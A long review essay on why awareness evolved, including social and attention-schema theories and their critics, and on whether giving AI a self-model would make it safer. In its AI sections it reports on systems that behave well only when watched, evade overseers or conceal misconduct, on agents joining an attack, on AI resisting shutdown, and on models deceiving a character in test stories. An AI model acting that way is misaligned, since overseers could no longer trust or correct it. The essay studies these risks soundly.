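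A cultural origin would also make it harder to say what mindreading is for. *How is mindreading really like reading* (2019), a commentary on Heyes's work, suggests that the hardest part of mindreading is working out which inferences are relevant, and that culture may contribute most by giving children an apprenticeship in this. If a colleague walks past without a greeting, she may be angry, shy or without her glasses, and her behaviour doesn't show which. A child learns from the people around him which explanation to consider first. Children can become good mindreaders by learning to ask different questions. A nurse's son may learn to ask whether someone who claims to be fine is frightened, while a card sharp's son may learn to ask what a stranger would like to believe.

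Babies might inherit a preference for kindness, but a large replication removed some of the evidence that they favour helpful strangers before anyone has taught them to. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies, the babies showed no preference for the helper, according to Interaksyon's *Are we moral blank slates at birth?*. Babies who don't prefer either character may still care about their mothers, so the result is little evidence about whether humans inherit concern for particular people.

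## What evolutionary reasoning can show about the function of awareness

Each of these theories explains some part of awareness as a response to a problem our ancestors faced, such as a rival to outwit or a partner to keep. Nobody can observe those ancestors, and De Weerd and Dung think reconstructions of their lives are weak evidence about consciousness until experiments on living humans and other animals have shown what consciousness does. They criticise what they call the evolution-first approach, which treats facts about the past as a foundation for testing theories of phenomenal consciousness. They grant for the sake of argument that consciousness evolved because it was useful.

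### The case against starting from the past

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Facts about the past can support a theory of consciousness in their own right only if they don't already depend on that theory.
2. The available facts come from fossils, from ancient tools, and from reasoning about what would have helped an animal survive.
3. These facts bear on consciousness only if we assume something about what consciousness does.
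4. We can test that assumption only on living humans and other animals.
5. So studies of the living have to come first.

A theorist who believes that consciousness needs a mammalian cortex must conclude that it began with the first mammals. If she then cites this date as support for her theory, her argument is circular, because the theory was her only reason for the date.

Evidence from skulls and tools depends on assumptions. A fossil skull may show that brain size increased, but that matters here only if the increase is related to consciousness. A stone axe suggests that its maker could reason in a certain way only because psychologists have some idea what making an axe demands of living people.

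Experiments on living people need assumptions too, but de Weerd and Dung think these are more modest. When a volunteer says she saw a flash on one trial and nothing on the next, the researcher only has to assume that her reports usually reflect her experience, an assumption most theories accept.

De Weerd and Dung's main example of the evolution-first approach is the philosopher Walter Veit, who answers this line of criticism in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2025). Veit starts from the Cambrian, when animals gained many more ways to act and so faced harder choices between them. He thinks pleasure and pain evolved as a common scale for making these choices. De Weerd and Dung reply that this shows at most that animals needed a scale, not that they needed to feel it. In *As Above, so Below?* (2025), De Weerd suggests that the evolutionary evidence can support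 a function for evaluation in general, whether or not consciousness is involved.

Andrews and Miller also start from the new flexibility of Cambrian animals, but they think feeling solved the problem of keeping groups together. Fossils can show the increase in flexibility that both theories need, but not which of the two problems feeling solved, if either.

Veit has also argued that self-consciousness can't be the basic form of consciousness, partly because it couldn't have evolved gradually. De Weerd and Dung point out that other researchers have described several degrees of it, from telling events in one's body apart from events outside it to awareness of oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences. They add that it is easy to tell a story in which self-consciousness came first, and give Humphrey's as an example. Veit also has evidence of a kind they respect, such as studies of patients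 whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, but it comes from studying living people rather than from evolutionary reasoning.

This criticism applies less to social theories about observable abilities. Without knowing what a chimpanzee feels, researchers can test whether it tracks what a rival has seen, then use the evolutionary tree to estimate when the ability arose. Graziano's theory also starts mostly from the present, with what living people claim about their experience. But he dates awareness by applying the theory to the animal evidence, so the dates can't also be evidence for the theory.

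De Weerd and Dung think evolutionary reasoning can contribute a lot once studies of living animals provide a starting point. If two distantly related species are conscious and their common ancestor wasn't, then consciousness evolved at least twice. If it has the same function in both, that is tentative evidence that the function is essential to it. Fossils can also help date consciousness. Some Cambrian arthropods had brains that resembled those of living crabs and spiders, so if living arthropods are conscious, consciousness in arthropods may be more than 500 million years old. Casts of fossil skulls suggest that brains grew when the first mammals evolved, which fits Humphrey's date for sentience, but only if he is right about what kind of brain feeling requires.

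### A slab of Cambrian tracks

Suppose palaeontologists find the tracks of twenty small animals on a Cambrian seabed. The tracks run side by side, scatter where a larger animal's track crosses them, and come together again a metre further on. This looks like strong evidence for Andrews and Miller's view that feeling first served to keep groups together.

The slab would show that these animals lived in a group and that they regrouped after something scattered them. It would therefore support the claim that Cambrian animals faced the problem that feeling supposedly solved. But there would be two explanations of how they solved it. Each animal may have felt bad alone, or a chemical trail may have turned it back towards the others without its feeling anything. By Bayes' rule,

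*odds that they felt it, after finding the slab* = *odds before* × (*chance of such tracks if they felt it* ÷ *chance of such tracks if they didn't*)

If we thought the two explanations equally likely, and each would produce such tracks 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 1. But if experiments on living animals had shown that unfelt signals rarely bring a scattered group back together, and would produce such tracks only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3 and the same tracks would raise the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of feeling. So the fossil becomes evidence about feeling only after researchers know what living animals need feeling for, and to learn that, they would have to be able to tell when living animals feel something.

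Fossils could more easily damage the hypothesis. If the first animals with flexible behavior turned out to have lived alone, they would have had no groups for feeling to hold together.

Evidence from living species raises the same difficulty. Andrews and Miller's argument from ancestry works better for group living than for consciousness. Biologists can watch bacteria cluster, but they disagree about which animals are conscious, and different answers imply different evolutionary histories.

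| If the animals that feel are | Feeling probably began | What this means for Andrews and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Only mammals and birds | Long after the Cambrian | Their date is wrong |
| All vertebrates and no other animals | In an early vertebrate, perhaps in the Cambrian | Their date fits |
| Vertebrates, arthropods and octopuses | Several times, or once before the Cambrian | Group life favoured feeling several times, or their date is wrong |
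| All animals, including sponges | Before animals had flexible behaviour | Feeling came before the problem it was meant to solve |

The family tree is the same in every row, so it can't tell us which row is right.

### Veit's defence of starting from evolution

Veit calls the criticism a straw man. He points out that biologists who study the evolution of the eye use experiments on human eyes, so an evolutionary theory of consciousness may use human evidence too. Evolution adds the constraint that a theory should explain how later kinds of experience could have developed from earlier ones, and a theory gains support if it also explains major changes in the history of animals. Veit thinks researchers who start from humans risk mistaking what is peculiar to people for what is basic to consciousness. He adds that human evidence becomes less reliable for species more distantly related to us.

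This last point is a good one, because tests that rely on people reporting what they saw can't be used on a crab. But the comparison with eyes leaves out the main difficulty, which is that biologists have no comparable evidence of which Cambrian animals were conscious. They can see that a trilobite had eyes, and optics explains what those eyes could do.

By relying on experiments with living people and animals, Veit also gives up much of the claim that de Weerd and Dung attacked, that facts about the past could serve as an independent foundation. He can still claim that, among theories that fit this evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that better explains the past. That doesn't yet favour a social theory, because his own theory about difficult choices explains the Cambrian at least as well as one about keeping groups together.

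### By-products, measurement and what counts as one trait

Mikhalevich describes three problems that any evolutionary account faces. One is that consciousness may be a by-product of another trait. She notes that by-product explanations are arguably more demanding than explanations by adaptation, although scientists often treat them as a way of giving up. A by-product explanation has to account for both why selection favoured the main trait and how development tied the by-product to it.

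The biologist Daichi Suzuki doubts that consciousness is an adaptation and treats it more as a by-product of the way brains predict. He also thinks that brain plans capable of consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, in arthropods, and in octopuses and their relatives. Veit answers that something useless would be unlikely to evolve several times. But if the machinery for prediction was useful enough to evolve three times, and always produced consciousness, then consciousness would have appeared three times without being useful itself.

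Another problem is measurement. We know neither what consciousness is for nor which species have it, and knowing either would help us work out the other. Researchers who choose a theory in advance may exclude animals by definition, for instance by requiring language. Those who choose a behavioural sign without any theory have little reason to trust it. Mikhalevich describes a middle way, in which researchers start with provisional signs and revise them as evidence comes in.

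Fitch and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained monkeys to hold down a button whenever they saw a face, then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. The monkeys alternately pressed and released the button, much as people in the same situation say that the face and the house alternate. Similar brain activity accompanies the switching in both species. This method would be much harder to use with a crab.

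The last problem is deciding what counts as one trait. Mikhalevich imagines that a quirk of development made all birds' feathers blue. Birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour, so selection for flight would not be selection for blueness. Likewise, every animal that avoids being alone might also feel lonely without the feeling helping it keep company. To show that loneliness itself is an adaptation, Andrews and Miller would need evidence that an animal with the same drive but no feeling would do worse. Feeling could also have begun as a by-product and become useful later.

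"Awareness" may cover several traits with different histories. When a woman sees a dog in the road, she feels alarm and attends to the dog. She may also notice that she is unsure which way it will run and tell her passenger. This kind of alarm may date back to the Cambrian. On Graziano's theory, her model of her own attention began as a way of controlling attention, perhaps also very long ago. Putting her doubt into words requires language and may require teaching. Awareness may therefore have no single evolutionary function, just as the throat serves eating, breathing and speech.

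Andrews and Miller accept that different parts of awareness may have different functions. If so, a social function for one part would be little evidence that another part has one. Even if people became able to report their doubts because it helped their partners, we would still not know why the woman's alarm feels bad.

### Why any of it is felt

In *Pondering “consciousness”*, a post written partly with ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad distinguishes the question of which animals feel from the question of why the things they do are felt as well as done. The post criticises most of the papers in the journal issue that Fitch and colleagues introduced for explaining only what organisms can do. According to the post, Andrews and Miller assume that social signals are felt and that coordination would fail if they weren't, which is what they need to explain.

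Harnad's objection is more radical than that of de Weerd and Dung, who think experiments could show what consciousness does. An experiment might find, for example, that a brain mechanism for making difficult choices behaves differently when people are aware of a stimulus than when they register it without awareness. Harnad could accept that result and still ask why the mechanism is felt at all.

One answer is that a feeling is not separate from what it does. Veit holds that to feel bad simply is to be in a state that coordinates the whole animal's behaviour, and that the feeling is what being in this state is like from the inside. If so, the state could not exist unfelt, just as water could not exist without H₂O. Selection for the state would be selection for the feeling, so the feeling could not be a by-product. Fitch and colleagues' reply to the zombie argument suggests the same conclusion.

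Harnad only needs to point out that nobody has shown an unfelt version to be impossible. Veit would need evidence that certain control states are feelings, comparable to the evidence chemists had that water is H₂O. He also has to say which states these are, since he thinks it is a mistake to infer sentience in bacteria, even though bacteria too evaluate their surroundings.

Neither position favours a social function over other functions. Harnad raises the same objection to theories of learning and choice, and Veit's view of feeling applies to solitary animals as well as social ones.

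### Findings that would raise or lower confidence

These findings would make a social function more likely:

- People coordinate better when they are aware of a partner's behaviour than when they register it without awareness, and awareness helps less in tasks they do alone. This would tie the benefit to awareness itself, and to company in particular.
- Some part of the self-model helps people deal with others, is of little use to someone alone, and develops early without teaching. It would be hard to explain such a feature if selection had favoured the model only for controlling one's own attention.
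- Signs of consciousness appear in many separate lineages after animals begin to live in groups, and rarely in lineages that stay solitary. Shared ancestry couldn't explain this pattern. But researchers would have to establish the signs without assuming that consciousness is social.
- Species that abandon group life lose some aspect of awareness, as snakes lost their legs. This would suggest that dealing with companions was what had maintained it. If they lost nothing, that would be weaker evidence against a social origin, because awareness may since have gained other uses.

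These would make it less likely:

- Bodily pain turns out to be common across the animal family tree, and distress at separation occurs on only a few branches. Social pain would then probably have developed from bodily pain.
- Animals whose ancestors apparently never lived in groups show convincing signs of feeling. In those lineages, at least, something other than group life must explain it.
- People coordinate just as well using cues they aren't aware of. Selection would then have had no reason to favour awareness for the sake of coordination.
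- Species that have lived alone for millions of years monitor their attention and confidence as well as their social relatives do. An animal's private needs would then seem enough to maintain these abilities.

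## Whether an evolved function carries over to a built system

Knowing why awareness evolved would not tell an engineer what a copy of it would do in a machine. Graziano thinks a copy would make the machine safer. In his January 2023 essay, published soon after ChatGPT's release and quoted by Futurism, he wrote that without consciousness people "would necessarily be sociopaths". He thought chatbots were still toys, but warned that a sociopathic machine with power over important decisions would be dangerous, and that a crisis might be only one to five years away.

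Graziano also proposed a reverse Turing test. In an ordinary Turing test, a person tries to work out whether they are talking to a human or a computer. In his version, the computer has to work this out. He thinks this would show whether it understands how conscious minds interact. A con man needs this skill too, because when he phones a victim he has to know whether he has reached a person or an answering machine.

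In his 2026 interview with PRISM, Graziano called conscious AI a safer choice than "zombie AI", which has no consciousness. He thinks today's language models have some of what consciousness requires, particularly in how they represent concepts, but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have.

Some organisations involved in this work have a stake in it. Conscium, a start-up that researches machine consciousness, seeded PRISM. AE Studio, a software company, funded the experiments by Farrell and colleagues. In *What's Consciousness?*, it reports that its collaboration with Graziano partly led to the 2023 essay, and says it has no financial incentive to hasten powerful AI.

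Only part of Graziano's case depends on evolution. He claims that consciousness helped to make humans prosocial, which is a matter of evolutionary history. He also predicts that self-modelling would make a machine cooperative, and researchers could test that without knowing how humans came to model themselves. In *The Attention Schema Theory*, Graziano gives two practical reasons to build conscious machines. First, evolution produced effective brains, so copying how they control attention might make AI more capable, though he admits that engineers may find better solutions. Second, and more compelling to him, an agent can't be socially competent unless it can attribute consciousness to itself and to others. He supports the second reason mainly with a comparison to human sociopaths.

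Awareness could have a different effect in a machine from the one it evolved for. It might make a robot kinder even if it evolved only to steer attention, or fail to do so even if it evolved for cooperation.

### What a copy can inherit

A selected function depends on evolutionary history, which a machine lacks. Human hearts pump blood because ancestors with good hearts had more children, whereas an artificial heart pumps blood because engineers designed it to. The artificial heart can play the same causal role as a natural one, but only once a surgeon has connected it to blood vessels.

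By-products of an evolved function may not carry over to a built system. Some mechanical heart pumps push blood in a steady stream, which leaves the patient with little or no pulse. If feeling is a by-product of the way brains model themselves, a machine might have the self-model without the feeling.

Training gives a machine a history of its own, because it keeps the changes that improve the machine's score. A self-model could therefore acquire a function in a machine much as a trait does in a species. But that function would depend on what the training rewarded. If a share-trading program developed a self-model because having one increased its profits, the self-model's function would be to make money, even if self-models helped our ancestors cooperate.

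Different histories can also lead to the same result. Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, point out that octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. In artificial networks trained to recognise objects, some units' activity matches that of neurons in the human visual system. Solé and Seoane think brains and machines often converge because they face the same constraints. So a machine with limited resources might develop something like an attention schema because, like a brain, it needs to control its attention.

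This is a good reason to expect similar solutions to similar problems, but a machine may not face the social problems that humans faced. Graziano also allows that a machine whose attention works differently might need a different self-model, and might not claim to be conscious in a sense people would recognise. Solé and Seoane argue that AI still lacks some of the major innovations that led to brains.

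### What makes human mindreaders behave well

Even an exact copy of the human self-model might have different effects in a machine, because those effects depend on the rest of the system. People who infer others' mental states also have other reasons to treat them well, and engineers would have to find substitutes for those reasons.

| In people | How it encourages good conduct | A possible substitute in a machine |
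|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A friend's suffering is painful to see | A goal that counts people's welfare |
| Dependence on partners | A partner's loss is also one's own | A reward that depends on the user's benefit |
| Reputation | Cheats lose future partners | A record of conduct that affects who uses the machine |
| Punishment | Cheats get hurt | Training that penalises bad conduct |

An engineer could give any of these substitutes to a machine with no self-model, or leave them all out of a machine that has one. Some of the substitutes would also be weaker than the originals. A bad record restrains a shopkeeper because he wants to stay in business, but it wouldn't restrain a machine that doesn't care whether anyone uses it.

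AE Studio argues that believing others are conscious makes people more inclined to collaborate with them than to exploit them. As an example, it says that people model a pet's attention, bond with it and would be horrified to eat it. But a deer hunter also models the deer's attention, so that he can get close enough to shoot. He may love his dog, but probably because he has lived with it for years, not because he thinks it is more conscious than the deer.

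A good self-model can even weaken the effect of reputation. Suppose a market trader can make £100 by cheating a customer, but will lose £1,000 of future trade if people find out. If *p* is the chance that they will, cheating loses him money on average when

1,000*p* > 100, which means *p* > 10%

A trader who gets caught cheating 20% of the time is better off being honest. A more skilled trader, who knows how he looks to others and notices when they become suspicious, may get caught only 5% of the time. He loses £50 on average for each £100 he makes by cheating, so he still profits from it. If he stays honest, it must be because of something like shame or concern for his customers.

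*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar danger from situational awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise facts about itself and its circumstances. A system that can tell when people are monitoring it could behave well only then, even if it felt nothing, so on this view safety depends on what the system can do. Farrell and colleagues found that networks with an attention schema became easier for other networks to predict, which might help a human overseer too. But they add that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition, so a system competing with its overseers would have a reason to become harder to understand.

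Agents can also cooperate with each other while harming others. The evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes giving machines a motive directly. According to USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), he thinks an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In 2019, he and a colleague outlined a machine that treats certain internal variables as its health and is designed to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it.

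Vulnerability alone would make a machine protect itself. It would treat people well only if harm to them upset its own balance, and its designers would have to build in that connection. They would in effect be choosing *s* in Tomasello's condition for helping, *sB* > *C*, where *s* is the helper's stake in the other, such as Ruth's stake in Sam, whom she needed for hunting. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made a similar choice when they built players that counted others' earnings as their own.

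Graziano told PRISM that current language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, the nerves that control such things as heartbeat and sweating. If engineers gave one of these models an attention schema, it might automatically perceive that a child was aware of something frightening, which on Graziano's account a sociopath can't do. But the model still wouldn't be moved by the child's fear if that takes emotion.

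### Whether training can supply the motive

One reply is that training could recreate the social pressures that made humans cooperative. *AI, Pinocchio, and the Evolution of Conscience* compares two accounts of those pressures. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham thinks that once people had language and weapons, they could safely gang up on bullies, shunning and sometimes killing them. Over thousands of generations, this made humans less hot-tempered and gave them a conscience that warns them what the group will punish. The anthropologist Robert Boyd gives a larger role to culture. People copied successful members of their groups, followed common customs, and came to care about rules they had first obeyed out of fear. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how to align AI with human society, wants to train it to respond to shared norms as well as individual preferences.

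Punishment can teach more than one lesson. A boy scolded by his mother for stealing biscuits may come to feel that stealing is wrong, or he may learn to steal them while she is out. USC Dornsife similarly argues that threatening to shut down an AI system that breaks moral rules might only teach it to avoid detection.

Engineers could imitate Wrangham's process more closely by discarding the systems that behave badly. Suppose they train 100 versions, ten of which would harm people if they got the chance, and their tests catch eight of the ten. Discarding those eight cuts the share of harmful versions from 10% to about 2%, but the tests couldn't catch the other two. If the engineers then build the next generation from the remaining versions, they may select for both good conduct and concealment. Human groups presumably had this problem too, and failed to remove some cheats who were charming.

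Another reply is that language models learn from human writing, which contains much kindness, apology and promise-keeping, so they may absorb human social dispositions without having lived among people. But the same writing also contains con men and villains such as Iago. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, has tested how easily chatbots take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. USC Dornsife reports that a little prompting was enough, and that the chatbots often became darker than she had asked. When she prompted them to be very prosocial, they became "kind of neutral".

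The article gives no figures, and playing a role when asked is different from having a disposition, since a gentle actor can play Iago. But Lulla also says that feeding a model a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make it hostile. When researchers told one model that the capital of Germany was Paris, it made racist remarks and talked about killing humans. If such a small change can do this, what the model has absorbed from human writing is less stable than most people's characters.

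If learning from human writing made AI systems kind, that would be good for safety, but it wouldn't support step 4, because the kindness would come from the writing and not from a self-model. Graziano also distinguishes his theory from the view that people learn to call themselves conscious as they might learn a ghost story. He thinks the attention schema is inborn, works below the level of language and constantly tracks the brain's own attention. A chatbot that says it is aware because people say so would have learned the story but would lack the schema. It might know that people have minds in much the way he thinks sociopaths know it.

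The best reply on Graziano's behalf is that a system can't care about minds it can't represent. A smoke alarm protects people without representing them, but only from the danger its designers had in mind. A robot looking after a man with dementia will meet situations that nobody planned for. If he refuses his bath, it needs to work out whether he is cold, embarrassed or frightened of the water. Without some model of what he perceives and feels, it could follow rules about bathing but couldn't act for his sake. Even a kind agent can do harm when it misunderstands someone, as the neighbour did who brought a widow lilies without knowing that they made her ill.

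This reply shows that representing minds is necessary for caring about them, but step 4 also requires that representing minds produce the caring. A thief could use the robot's model of the man to tell when he is too confused to notice his watch is missing. The reply also leaves open whether the machine must attribute consciousness to itself. Graziano thinks people use one model to attribute consciousness to themselves and to others, but an engineer could train a machine to recognise fear in people without giving it any view about whether it feels fear itself.

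### Whether a machine should believe that it is conscious

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues for the opposite of Graziano's proposal. He wants engineers to design AI so that theories of consciousness apply to it as little as possible, and to give it good reason to believe that it isn't conscious. One of his models is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output in a single step. He argues that it has so little internal structure that almost no credible theory would count it as conscious.

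Hoel thinks a machine that knew it wasn't conscious would have no selfish reason to resist being shut down, and couldn't use its own welfare to justify seeking power. He is particularly worried about a machine that believes it is conscious and reasons as a utilitarian, aiming for the greatest total wellbeing. Such a machine might conclude that vast numbers of happy AI systems matter more than humanity. Hoel accepts that other dangers would remain, including deception and people using AI to do harm.

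Most of his argument assumes that the machine already wants to do what is morally right and only needs to learn whose welfare counts. Philosophers often use the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it learned that it wasn't conscious, it would still resist being shut down, because a shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. It would also know that humans are conscious, but it wouldn't care. Hoel and Graziano both expect a belief about consciousness to produce behavior that also requires a motive.

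Graziano and Hoel disagree about what a machine should believe about consciousness. Graziano says that sociopaths attribute consciousness to themselves but don't automatically attribute it to others. Hoel wants machines to attribute it to people but not to themselves. Graziano thinks people use one model to attribute consciousness to both themselves and others, so Hoel's goal might be hard to achieve in a machine built the same way. The machine could still conclude from evidence that people are conscious, but Graziano would compare that to a sociopath's intellectual knowledge that others are conscious, which doesn't stop the sociopath from harming them.

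### Whether a machine could be conscious at all

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, would object to an earlier step in the argument. In *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* (Nautilus, 2023), he argues that consciousness is closely tied to being alive and rooted in living things' drive to stay alive. If he is right, copying the brain's model of its attention into a computer would not make the computer conscious. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for a longer defence of this view.

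Graziano could accept much of this, because his theory is about the claim to be conscious, and a computer could make that claim on the same basis as a brain. Whether Seth's objection damages step 4 depends on what made people cooperative. If it was information about their own and others' attention, a machine could have that information without being alive. If it was feeling, as with Andrews and Miller's Cambrian animals, which felt bad when alone, a machine that can't feel would lack the benefit.

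Seth admits he may be wrong about life and consciousness, but thinks being wrong would be a further reason not to build conscious machines. A conscious AI would have interests of its own, which would make it harder to keep in line with human values. Engineers might also create enormous suffering without recognising it. Graziano would answer that a machine without consciousness is more dangerous. But engineers can make the choice he describes between conscious and zombie AI only if they can tell which kind they are building.

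In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that nobody will be able to tell in time whether AI systems are conscious. Several leading theories of consciousness allow for conscious machines in the near future, while Seth and the philosophers Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith think such machines are far off, if possible at all. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. If Schwitzgebel is right, engineers who want to make AI safer would do better to work on things they can test, such as whether a system keeps its promises when nothing indicates that it is being watched.

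### When people believe that a machine is conscious

Rose Guingrich, a researcher in Graziano's laboratory, is less interested in whether AI is conscious than in what happens when people think it is, according to *Exploring Machine Consciousness*. She and Graziano connect this with his theory, which holds that people automatically attribute awareness to others. PRISM says Graziano thinks chatbots are already changing people through social contagion, and that most heavy users of companion chatbots in Guingrich's research report positive effects on their human relationships.

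This is a claim about people, and it could be true even if the machines had no self-model. A lonely man who practises conversation with a chatbot may become more comfortable talking to his colleagues, whether or not the chatbot is aware of him. The finding also relies on people's reports about a chatbot they chose to use heavily. Those whose relationships suffered may have stopped using it, or may not have noticed the harm.

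Seth expects some harmful effects. People who feel that a machine cares about them may trust it too much, or put its supposed welfare ahead of that of animals that can suffer. If they mistreat it while still feeling that it is conscious, they may get used to ignoring the apparent suffering of others. He also thinks people who expect a machine to act like a conscious human may badly mispredict what it will do. If he is right, a machine that seemed conscious could make its users more polite to one another but worse at noticing when it was deceiving them.

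## Experiments with artificial agents that model themselves

Step 4 of Graziano's argument is that a machine with a human-like self-model would be more prosocial. Researchers can test part of this without settling whether machines are conscious. They train networks to predict some of their own workings and compare them with networks that lack this training.

A self-model can be useful even to an agent that doesn't interact with others. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, compared robots that learned to predict their own movements with robots that learned directly by trial and error. The more ways a robot could move, the more the self-model helped, and this factor accounted for about 90% of the variation in the benefit. That fits the view that self-models first evolved to control a complicated body. The experiments below test whether self-models also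 help agents deal with one another.

### Networks that predict themselves

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, built agents for two team games. In one, agents that each saw part of the scene tried to avoid ghosts, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze. They compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a module that could model it. In the best design, which followed Graziano's theory, the module learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch parts of it off.

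Liu and colleagues called the advantage of an attention schema marginal and their results preliminary. A later paper that Graziano co-wrote overstates the finding, citing their study as evidence that an attention schema greatly improves performance in cooperative settings. It's also unclear whether the agents were modelling one another. The ghosts moved at random, so an agent that controlled its own attention better might have avoided them better even if it ignored its teammates.

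That later paper, by Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, looked at what self-prediction does to a network that works alone. Some networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, some to sort small photographs, and some to tell good film reviews from bad ones. Some of each kind also had to predict the activity of their own inner units. Training lowered a combined error:

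*total error* = *w*₁ × *error on the main task* + *w*₂ × *error in predicting itself*

Suppose a network predicts that one of its units will have an activity of 5, and the activity turns out to be 7. Training can reduce the error by moving the prediction towards 7 or by moving the unit's activity towards 5. A network can therefore improve its self-predictions by making its own activity easier to predict.

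The self-predicting networks became simpler. More of the connections in their final layer had strengths close to zero, and an estimate of their effective number of parameters was lower. The researchers removed the self-predicting part before measuring, so the simplification was in the rest of the network. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed about the same, though the smallest networks trained on digits failed to learn it when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

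Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler networks should also be easier for others to predict, and so make better partners. They didn't test this, because none of their networks had a partner.

### Judging another network's attention

Farrell and colleagues did test it, using the design that Liu's team had found best. Their networks were transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Each network cut a picture into 256 patches and gave every patch a set of attention scores, which determined how much the other patches influenced how the network processed it. The networks learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks.

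Half the networks also had an attention schema, an extra module that received the result of the network's attention. The module predicted the network's final attention and set some of the attention scores to zero. Classifying pictures counted for 95% of the training goal and predicting attention for 5%.

The researchers then recorded each network's attention as it processed new pictures, and made scrambled copies by shuffling the attention scores. They trained other networks on 1,314 labelled examples to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones. These classifiers had already learned a different picture task from the networks whose attention they classified, and only their final layers were updated in the new training. The table shows how often they were right. Guessing would give 50%.

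| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged network has a schema** | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| **Judged network has no schema** | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Giving the judged network a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, while giving the judge one raised it by about 6. The judge's schema added less than 2 points unless the judged network had one too. So the schema mainly made a network easier to read. A machine like this might gain little skill at reading people, whose attention works very differently from its own.

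The schema didn't make networks better at classifying pictures, either at first or when they learned a second picture task. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to judging attention and doesn't come from having a more complicated network.

However, networks with a schema differed from the others in two ways, because the module both predicted attention and switched some of it off. The attention patterns the judges saw from these networks contained many zeros as a result. Shuffling a pattern of zeros and larger scores may leave more obvious traces than shuffling a smoother one. If so, switching attention off may have made these networks easier to read, even if predicting their own attention made no difference. Testing networks with only one of the two abilities would settle this.

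### Colouring a picture together

In the last experiment, two networks coloured a picture over many turns. Each could see which pixels it and its partner had already coloured, but not what the partner would choose next. On every turn, both received the same reward:

*R* = 0.5*n* / (1 + 1.7*m*)

Here *n* is the number of new pixels they coloured and *m* is the number they both chose. Suppose each picks ten new pixels. If none coincide, *n* is 20 and the reward is 10. If two coincide, *n* is 18 and the reward is 9/4.4, or about 2. They could get about the same reward by picking two pixels each with no overlap, so a network that can't predict its partner should colour very little.

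| Pair | Average reward | Average overlap in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a schema | 2.04 | 54.51 |
| One has a schema | 1.91 | 54.89 |
| Neither has a schema | 1.76 | 57.79 |

Pairs of networks with schemas earned about 16% more than pairs without. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner with a schema continued to colour few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the network without a schema had learned to predict its partner, but that the partner couldn't predict it. This matches the judging experiment, where the schema mostly made the network that had it easier to read. But a partner that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even if it is unpredictable, so the network with the schema may have helped simply by colouring so few.

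Because the reward was shared, cooperation was built into the task, and it didn't matter which network did the colouring. If each had earned points only for its own pixels, the one with the schema would have scored lower than its partner, unless it had learned to play differently. Farrell and colleagues did not test separate or opposed rewards. Their networks coordinated better, but they had no opportunity to cheat a partner or to give anything up for one.

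Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account of this research in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, writing that self-knowledge can produce cooperation "despite no explicit programming for cooperation". They overlook that the shared reward in the colouring task effectively programmed the agents to cooperate. They also credit Premakumar and colleagues with showing that networks become more predictable to others in a prosocial way, although those networks worked alone.

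### Training a language model to treat others like itself

Another method is meant to change how a model behaves towards others by changing how it represents them. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took the idea from brain research suggesting that people feel empathy partly because they represent other people's states the way they represent their own. They worked at AE Studio, which also funded Premakumar's experiments.

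Researchers gave a language model pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. One prompt cast the model as someone who wanted to steal an item and had it suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wanted to steal the item, and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts at one layer, then adjusted the model to reduce that difference, a method they called self-other overlap training.

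They tested the models with a story in which the model and Bob both want to steal the more valuable of two objects, and only the model knows where each one is. Bob asks which room has the valuable object. The table shows how often three models sent him to the wrong room.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
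| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training also worked when the researchers changed the names, goals and wording. In a treasure hunt story, both larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time. The larger models did slightly worse on a general test of ability after the training. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in a simple simulated world, where one agent had learned to lure another into a trap.

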